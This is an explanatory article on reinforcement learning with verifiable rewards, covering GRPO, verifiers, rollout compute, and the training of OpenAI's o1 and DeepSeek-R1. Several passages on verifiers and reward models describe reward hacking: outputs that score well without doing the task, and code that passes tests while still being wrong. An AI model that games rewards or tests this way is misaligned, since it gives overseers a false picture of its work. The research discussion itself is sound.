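# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: what is known about its part in recent AI progress, and why its scaling is hard to see from outside the companies

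## How verifiable rewards train a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program marks each attempt, and a training algorithm changes the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Typical tasks are mathematics problems with a single answer and programming problems that come with tests. AI developers began using the method on a large scale around the time of OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), two models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the progress since then is due to RLVR, because the companies that spend the most on it publish few details.

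A language model is a neural network that receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same model can answer the same question differently each time, and RLVR depends on this variation. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the network behaves.

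### The stages before RLVR

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of web pages, books and program code. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to grade the predictions, and the model learns from every token. The result is called the base model. It has learned many facts and techniques, but it only continues text, so it may well follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer.

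Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining but on far less text. SFT is limited because the model learns to imitate the answers it is given. DeepSeek skipped SFT for an experimental model, R1-Zero. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the researchers suspected human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding others.

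Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is used for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to judge whether the explanation is clear and complete. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. *Tülu 3* (2024), a report by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes SFT followed by preference training as the standard early recipe for post-training, which is all training after pretraining.

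### The loop

RLVR keeps the reinforcement learning of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program called the verifier. One pass through the training loop works as follows, with DeepSeek's settings for R1-Zero as the example.

1. The training software draws a batch of tasks: 32 questions for R1-Zero.
2. The model in its current state writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each task. R1-Zero wrote 16 per question, hence 512 per step, each of up to 32,768 tokens (later 65,536).
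3. The verifier scores every rollout, most simply with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The algorithm turns the scores into advantages. An advantage is a number for how much better or worse a rollout did than the model usually does on that task.
5. An optimiser changes the weights. The tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so. The new weights go to the machines that generate text, and the next batch begins.

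R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Rollouts are longer when the task involves tools, because the model repeatedly writes a command and receives its output before the verifier scores the final result.

Nobody shows the model a solution during the training loop, so the algorithm can reinforce only what the model has already produced, even if rarely. Lambert describes the effect as turning behaviours that occasionally work in the base model into robust ones.

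### GRPO and a worked example

A score of 1 means little by itself. If the model nearly always solves the task, one more success is no news, whereas a success on a task that it nearly always fails is worth a good deal. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model does on the task at hand. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets it from an extra network called the value model, typically about as large as the language model, which has to be in memory and in training the whole time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): take the average score of the rollouts on the same task. For rollout *i* in a group of *G* rollouts with scores *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage is

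*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose that the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. For right-or-wrong scores with *k* successes the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, here √12/8 = 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Two successes at +1.73 and six failures at −0.58 cancel out, as they must. Other results for a group of eight:

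| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

In the usual version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If one of the two successful attempts contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. The mistake becomes less likely only over many rollouts, because it appears more often in failed attempts.

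Two mechanisms keep a single batch from changing the model too much. The algorithm clips the update once a token's new probability has moved too far from its old one, and many versions add a penalty for distance from a reference copy of the model. The penalty appears to be optional, since *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out, as several earlier large training projects did.

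GRPO and RLVR often appear together, but neither requires the other. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with scores from a learned reward model, and Lambert and colleagues used a verifier with PPO.

### Why task difficulty matters

When all eight attempts at a task fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task does not change the weights. The same happens when all eight succeed, so the computer time used on the attempts is wasted in both cases.

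Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often every rollout in a group gets the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from that group. If the model solves a task with probability *p*, this happens to a group of *G* rollouts with probability *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight. That figure is specific to the collection and to the model used to measure the solve rates, and a better choice of problems would lower it. They also show that, for right-or-wrong scores, the standard deviation in GRPO's formula sets the strength of the update, so the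 model learns most from a task when its attempts split evenly between right and wrong. Larger groups help with hard tasks but require more computation. Getting 95% of the signal that an unlimited number of rollouts would give takes a group of 11 for a task the model solves half the time, and a group of 69 for one it solves 5% of the time.

Developers can also discard the unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. The open RL training system described in *DAPO* (2025) does this, partly because the number of tasks the model always solves keeps growing during training. This method requires more sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that, at success rate *p*, a task takes an expected 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 attempts to yield at least one success and one failure. That is 3 attempts at a 50% success rate, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. It also points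 out that reports on such runs tend to count only the steps in which the model learned, although the sampling may have taken about five times as many. Anyone estimating a run's compute from its published number of steps has to know which steps were counted.

Researchers differ on how much the formula's details matter. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to very easy and very hard tasks. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math it raises these tasks' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. Some researchers regard this as a bias and drop the division. But when Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics with the division, without it, and with a version computed over the whole batch, the results were similar. The supply of tasks at the right difficulty is probably a more serious constraint, because none of these versions produces a training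 signal from a task when all eight attempts fail.

### What a verifier can check

A verifier applies a fixed rule, whereas a reward model gives an estimate learned from a limited set of comparisons. A language model trained on that estimate tends to drift towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for R1's reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen such models lead to reward hacking (high scores for work that does not do the task as intended) in large runs, and because retraining them takes further computation. DeepSeek did train reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where it had no rule to apply, but used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second RL stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's, and found the results noisier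 and worse on grade-school mathematics. Verifiers avoid the particular weakness of a learned score, but they are still open to other forms of reward hacking.

For mathematics problems, the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box, and a short program extracts that answer and compares it with the answer key. This check can mark correct answers as wrong if it is too strict about how they are written. When Lambert and colleagues evaluated models on MATH, a set of competition problems, they found that extracting the answer in three alternative ways instead of one sometimes raised the measured score by up to 10 points. They used the same lenient method for the training rewards. Rewarding unsound work is a harder error to remove, because the program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. The method also doesn't work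 for problems that ask for a proof, since they have no short answer to compare.

For code, the verifier runs the program against tests. It doesn't need a reference solution, and two quite different programs can both earn the reward. Some developers give partial credit for each test passed, while others give a reward of 1 only if all tests pass. Either way, the reward reflects only the cases the tests cover, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

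Formal proofs offer the strictest check. The model writes its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, and a small, well-tested program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already established. Because the check covers the reasoning, a lucky guess earns no reward. The formal version of the theorem may still fail to express what the mathematician meant, in which case even a perfect proof of it is of little use. Someone also has to translate the problems into formal language first.

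The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3*, published in November 2024, two months after o1. Lambert recalls that his group first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". A ground truth is a single right answer, whereas "verifiable" also covers tasks such as writing code or following precise instructions, where many answers can pass a test. The group trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test.

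The idea predates the name RLVR. Lambert and colleagues call their method novel, but in the same passage they describe it as a simplified form of earlier work, including a line of research from 2022 in which a model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Their gains were modest. In the 8-billion-weight model, RLVR raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the average over all benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.8. RLVR was a short final stage after two other kinds of post-training.

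### Measures of success and of computation

Because a model's answers vary, its success rate depends on how many tries it gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds one time in four, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.94, as in an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Evaluators do not know the true success rate, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives results that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the usual remedy. Draw *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that contain at least one correct one:

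pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

Pass@1 and pass@k for large *k* can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half scores 0.5 on both pass@1 and pass@100. A model that solves every problem one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 0.05 but a pass@100 of 0.99. RLVR with right-or-wrong scores directly optimizes pass@1, which is the average reward.

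Developers commonly measure computation in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip on which developers train models. The final RLVR run for the smallest Tülu 3 model took 65 hours on 8 GPUs, or 520 GPU-hours, and the run for the largest took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or 11,776 GPU-hours. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires knowing which chip was used and how close it ran to its peak speed. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at the precision usual in training, but in practice no run sustains that rate.

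RL compute is the computation used to generate rollouts, score them and update the model's weights. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer users, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. Generating text is the same operation in both cases, but it counts as RL compute when it is done to train the model.

Accounts of RL compute can differ in what they include. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a comparatively small project, reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its RLVR stage, or 2,472 including failed attempts. Continued pretraining, SFT and preference training together took 327 GPU-hours.

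### Why generation takes most of the time

Generating answers usually takes the largest share of RL compute. In their survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured it at 49% of training-step time with fairly short answers and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65% to 72%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and above 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. These systems differ in much besides answer length, but in both papers that varied length, generation's share was higher with longer answers.

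Generating rollouts is slow partly because a model has to write its tokens in order. For each new token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again, and it spends much of its time waiting for them instead of calculating. During the update, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of its tokens in parallel. Pretraining always works this way because it uses text that someone else has already written. RLVR has to generate its own text, with several rollouts per task, and it must keep generating more because each update changes the model and rollouts from the old version soon become outdated.

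Uneven rollout lengths add to the delay. In the longer RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, the larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and the other chips had to wait for them. Generation took 770 of the 889 seconds in a typical step. *History Rhymes* reports a step in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Many developers now let some GPUs generate continuously while others train. Khatri and colleagues found that this arrangement reaches the same performance with less computation. The drawback is that slightly outdated weights generate part of every batch.

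Checking answers often takes very little time compared with generating them. In the short first RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, scoring took about eleven seconds over 150 steps. (Generation usually takes longer than the updates, but in this stage it took 23% of the larger model's time and the updates took 41%.) Checking can take much longer when the verifier runs a long test suite or calls another model.

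These are shares of time, and therefore of GPU-hours, not of FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes about 6. If every rollout is used in one update, generation accounts for only about a quarter of the operations, even though it takes most of the time. Discarded groups raise that fraction, because the model generates them but never trains on them. Converting an RL run's GPU-hours into FLOP as though the chips had been as busy as in pretraining will probably give too high a figure.

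## September 2024 to January 2025: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed the model's abilities to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer. The post gives many results but almost no detail about the method. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, with a long account of how it was trained.

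### OpenAI's results and the two curves

OpenAI's main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 problems with whole-number answers, so a program can mark them. On the 2024 papers, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt at each (the body of OpenAI's post gives 12%). o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. In 2024 OpenAI already regarded the easier sets GSM8K and MATH as useless for separating the best models, and by 2026 the same is true of school contests like AIME.

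o1's gains over GPT-4o were uneven. On MATH, o1 scored 94.8% to GPT-4o's 60.3%, and its rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces was 1,673 to GPT-4o's 808. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that depends more on knowledge, o1 scored 90.8% to GPT-4o's 88.0%. Human raters who compared answers without knowing their source preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

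OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same rules as the other contestants. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the permitted 50, it would have passed the gold-medal threshold.

The post opens with two scatter plots of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute spent on training and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and in both plots accuracy rises smoothly with compute. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the research organisation Forethought warns that such charts look healthier than they are, because a steady rise in accuracy comes at an exponentially rising cost. A straight line on this kind of chart has the form

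accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same *b* points. If *b* were 20 (an invented figure, since OpenAI published no slope), going from 20% to 80% would take a thousand times the compute. The line must also bend at some point, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The two plots look alike, but their axes probably cover very different amounts of compute. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run but nowhere near that much on a single answer.

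### What the announcement left out

OpenAI put no units on either axis, so outsiders cannot read off how much compute o1 received. It is also unclear what the training axis measures, though it is more likely to be compute for the reasoning stage alone than total training compute, including pretraining. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, the research institute Epoch AI says it thinks total compute is unlikely, because the points at the low end would then be versions of o1 with highly incomplete pretraining, and OpenAI would have had to train many of them.

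OpenAI did not say which algorithm it used, what tasks it trained o1 on, how it scored the model's attempts or how large the model was. The claim that o1 learned from automatic checks is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because the model improved most on tasks with checkable answers.

The post includes o1-preview's complete reasoning on several difficult problems, but users of the product saw only a model-written summary. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one of several reasons for hiding the full reasoning. Other developers therefore had no steady source of o1's reasoning text to study or train on.

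### Work before and alongside R1

DeepSeek had been working with some of the same methods before o1 appeared. *DeepSeekMath*, from February 2024, describes a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek first trained further on a mixture including 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text, then improved with GRPO. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, the model solved 51.7% of MATH problems without outside tools, and 60.9% when its answer was chosen by a vote over 64 attempts. DeepSeek found that GRPO helped even after SFT had brought the model to a high score. For R1, DeepSeek kept GRPO, moved to a far larger base model and dropped the learned reward model for reasoning tasks.

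Kimi k1.5 is better described as parallel work, though it is sometimes counted as a precursor. The Kimi Team published *Kimi k1.5: Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* in January 2025, the same month R1 was released. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) cites it alongside QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team announced in March 2025 under a title that also included reinforcement learning.

### R1-Zero

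DeepSeek built R1-Zero to test how far reinforcement learning could go without examples of reasoning to imitate. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek prompted the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. Neither depended on the content or length of the reasoning.

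The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 with single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. A majority vote raised the final figure to 86.7%. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to 90%.

The starting score of 15.6% makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was, because base models are poor at answering questions. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built on the same base, scored 39.2%, so conventional post-training could have produced about 24 of the 62 points. The remaining 39 are still a very large gain from a reward based on an answer check and a formatting rule. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, R1-Zero scored 50.0% and DeepSeek-V3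 scored 36.2%.

OpenAI's post had left open whether a simple reward for the final outcome is enough for large gains on mathematics and contest programming. This result showed that it is, at least when the base model is strong. Nobody has to write out worked solutions or judge the intermediate steps. GRPO was probably not essential to these gains. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse on MATH with one setting at its default value, but came close to GRPO once the researchers had tuned that setting.

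DeepSeek also found that the size of the base model mattered. In its early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights showed no meaningful improvement on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The gains appeared only in models with at least 32 billion weights. But a later experiment in the same paper used Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of RL, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary post-training. Perhaps heavy pretraining on mathematics can partly make up for a small size.

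Contamination could have inflated the AIME 2024 scores. DeepSeek-V3-Base has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, after the contest, so its pretraining text could have included the problems and solutions. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a ten-word sequence with test questions or solutions, but it concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a stronger check because it took place after R1's release, so memorised problems cannot explain much of R1's score on it. The finished R1 averaged 11.3 of 15 problems, or 75%, and o1 averaged 12.

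### Longer answers

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, probably because longer attempts left room to check the work and try another approach, so they succeeded more often and the algorithm reinforced them. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this change an "aha moment", after a phrase in one of the model's solutions.

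At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, the researchers doubled the limit on answer length, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The late part of its training curve therefore reflects that change as well as further training. The model also used far more inference compute on each problem at the end of the run than at the beginning, so the curve combines improvement from training with improvement from more inference compute. OpenAI's training curve may do the same.

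### The full R1 recipe

R1-Zero was not usable as a product because it mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, produced text that was hard to read, and did poorly outside mathematics, code and science. DeepSeek made R1 in four stages.

1. DeepSeek collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero for several thousand prompts. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a conversational first-person style, and the company fine-tuned the base model on the result.
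2. It applied RL to reasoning tasks, much as for R1-Zero, but with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered scores on code.
3. The model from stage 2 then wrote several answers to each of a large set of prompts, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. The company added about 200,000 others, including writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
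4. In a second round of RL, it combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for general requests.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek introduced learned rewards only after stages 2 and 3 had made the model's reasoning solid, because such rewards are risky while reasoning is still fragile.

DeepSeek published scores after every stage:

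| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 (SFT) | Stage 2 (RL) | Stage 3 (SFT) | Stage 4 (final R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, % | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing), % | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
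| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests), % | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1, trained with the whole recipe, scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, a gain of less than one problem out of the 30 in the two 2024 exams. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it got 78.8% compared with R1-Zero's 88.1%. The extra training stages mainly improved programming and enabled the model to follow instructions and hold an ordinary conversation.

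DeepSeek's list of training settings has both SFT stages starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base. (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* instead describes the second as continuing from the stage 2 model.) If the list is right, DeepSeek discarded the weights from stage 2 and kept only the text that the model generated. Stage 3 then raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 78.1% by imitation alone, and the final RL stage added less than two points. Most of R1's skill at mathematics therefore reached its final weights through SFT, but RL was still necessary because RL-trained models had written the reasoning examples. Anyone who looks only at the last stage of training could easily miss that contribution.

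R1 improved much less on software engineering. It resolved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source programs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek says it had applied little RL to such tasks because checking a solution takes a long time, which slows training.

### RL compared with distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, without any RL. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, about three times as many as GPT-4o.

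To find out whether RL could have done as well, DeepSeek applied it directly to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. It compared the result with its distilled version of the same base model:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B after RL | Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
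| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher than the RL-trained model on every test and took far less work to train. At 512 attempts per step, the RL run generated more than five million in total, whereas the distilled model trained on 800,000 finished examples, two or three times each. However, the comparison leaves out the work of producing R1 and covers only one model size and one RL recipe. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

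The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on AIME, 72.6% to 63.6%, without any RL training of its own. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a high score on a reasoning test how much RL a developer did, or whether it did any.

### Whether o1 used the same recipe

R1's scores were close to those of the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 and o1 solved 79.2%. On Codeforces, R1 was rated 2,029 and o1 2,061. o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and by 47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The similar scores make it plausible that the two companies used related methods, but the distilled models show that quite different training can also produce similar scores.

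DeepSeek had tried two more elaborate methods and given up on both. The first was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and it expected the language model to exploit any model trained to do the scoring. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. The search was harder in text, which has vastly more possible continuations. It also needs a second model to evaluate unfinished answers, and that model proved difficult to train. DeepSeek adds that its failures do not prove that either method is unworkable. OpenAI may have succeeded with one of them, or with something else. After training, OpenAI used a learned scoring function to pick o1's best answer out of 1,000, but it does not say in its post whether it also used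 that function during training.

R1-Zero may also have owed something to OpenAI's models. In the supplement to the September 2025 *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data included web pages with a significant number of answers from OpenAI models, but denies adding them on purpose. The data ended in July 2024, so those answers must have come mostly from models older than o1. In the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment, RL also improved a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any o1 output was public. DeepSeek believes the reasoning text in its pretraining data helped the base model produce plausible attempts for RL to select from, so it is unclear how much of R1-Zero's ability was new.

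Even so, Epoch AI describes DeepSeek as the main exception among frontier developers, most of which have revealed relatively little about how they train reasoning models. DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine the models for the *Nature* publication, which is rare for an AI company, according to Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Nature Asia's summary of the journal version gives the same scores, 77.9% and 79.8%. One researcher told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that R1 had been "quite influential" in the field.

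DeepSeek's account of its RL data still has gaps. It lists about 80,000 reasoning tasks: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems listed separately. But it also says that R1-Zero's 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the data. At 32 questions a step, that implies a pool of roughly 208,000 questions, more than twice the number listed, so R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one DeepSeek describes. In the revised paper, DeepSeek announces a public release of the RL data but gives the placeholder "xxx" instead of an address.

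Neither company's results show how far the gains continue. OpenAI's training plot ends at an unknown amount of compute. R1-Zero's run ended at step 10,400, soon after the change in the length limit, and DeepSeek did not fit the curve with a formula that could be used to forecast further gains. In 2024, OpenAI wrote only that the constraints on scaling this kind of training differ substantially from those on pretraining, and that it was still investigating them.

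## 2025: How much compute went into RL

Several AI developers said in 2025 that they were rapidly increasing the compute they used for RL, but few said how much they used. The public evidence consists of charts without units, a remark about spending, GPU-hours for a few open models, and outsiders' calculations from published training settings. These figures use different units and cover different training stages, so estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of a hundred.

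### Charts from OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. The livestream announcing o3 included a chart of both models' AIME accuracy against training compute, with the final version of o3 plotted at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI thinks it showed only RL compute, as OpenAI's earlier chart for o1 did. The first version of o1 on the new chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about 25% of the problems, which would be unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

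o1's RL compute is unknown, so a tenfold increase over it does not give an absolute figure. The increase could have come from more tasks, more rollouts per task, longer rollouts or a larger model, and the chart does not separate these. OpenAI also has not said what it counts as RL compute. Finding suitable problems and reward methods may take many parallel experiments, and Epoch AI warns that these could cost far more than the main run. Even the more open developers do not publish that cost.

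Khatri and colleagues report a "similar leap" from Grok 3 to Grok 4, the models of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Unlike OpenAI's chart, xAI's July 2025 chart for Grok 4 showed RL compute about as large as pretraining compute. Neither chart had units, and a bar on a launch slide is weak evidence for an exact ratio. Still, a large developer was publicly claiming that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute.

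### Amodei's remark on spending

In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on the RL stage. He said that increasing spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI, which quotes the passage, can't tell whether the $0.1 million and $1 million figures refer to particular models or are only illustrative. Amodei was presumably guessing about other companies' models from Anthropic's own data.

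The cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, gives a rough way to convert the dollar figures into compute. That pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have cost about $6 million at a typical rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, $1 million buys about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and $200 million buys about 10²⁶, roughly the size of the largest training runs at the time. These conversions probably overstate the compute used in RL, since chips usually do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. The remark suggests that in January 2025 RL runs were at least a hundred times smaller than the largest pretraining runs, and that there were plans to close the gap.

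### Two estimates from published settings

When a developer publishes GPU-hours, outsiders can estimate the operations from the hardware:

RL compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization,

where utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieved. Nvidia gave the hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an open model with 253 billion weights. Its RL stage for reasoning took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization, a typical value for large pretraining runs:

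140,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Nvidia developed the model from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta pretrained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the RL stage used about 0.4% as much compute as that pretraining.

The 30% utilization is the weakest assumption in this estimate. Epoch AI's later *R&D vs training compute* assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining but only 5% to 20% for RL, because much of RL is generating text. With the RL range, the estimate for Nvidia's run falls to between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The estimate could also be too low by up to a factor of two, because Nvidia generated the rollouts with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 is twice as fast. In every case, RL compute stays below 1% of pretraining compute.

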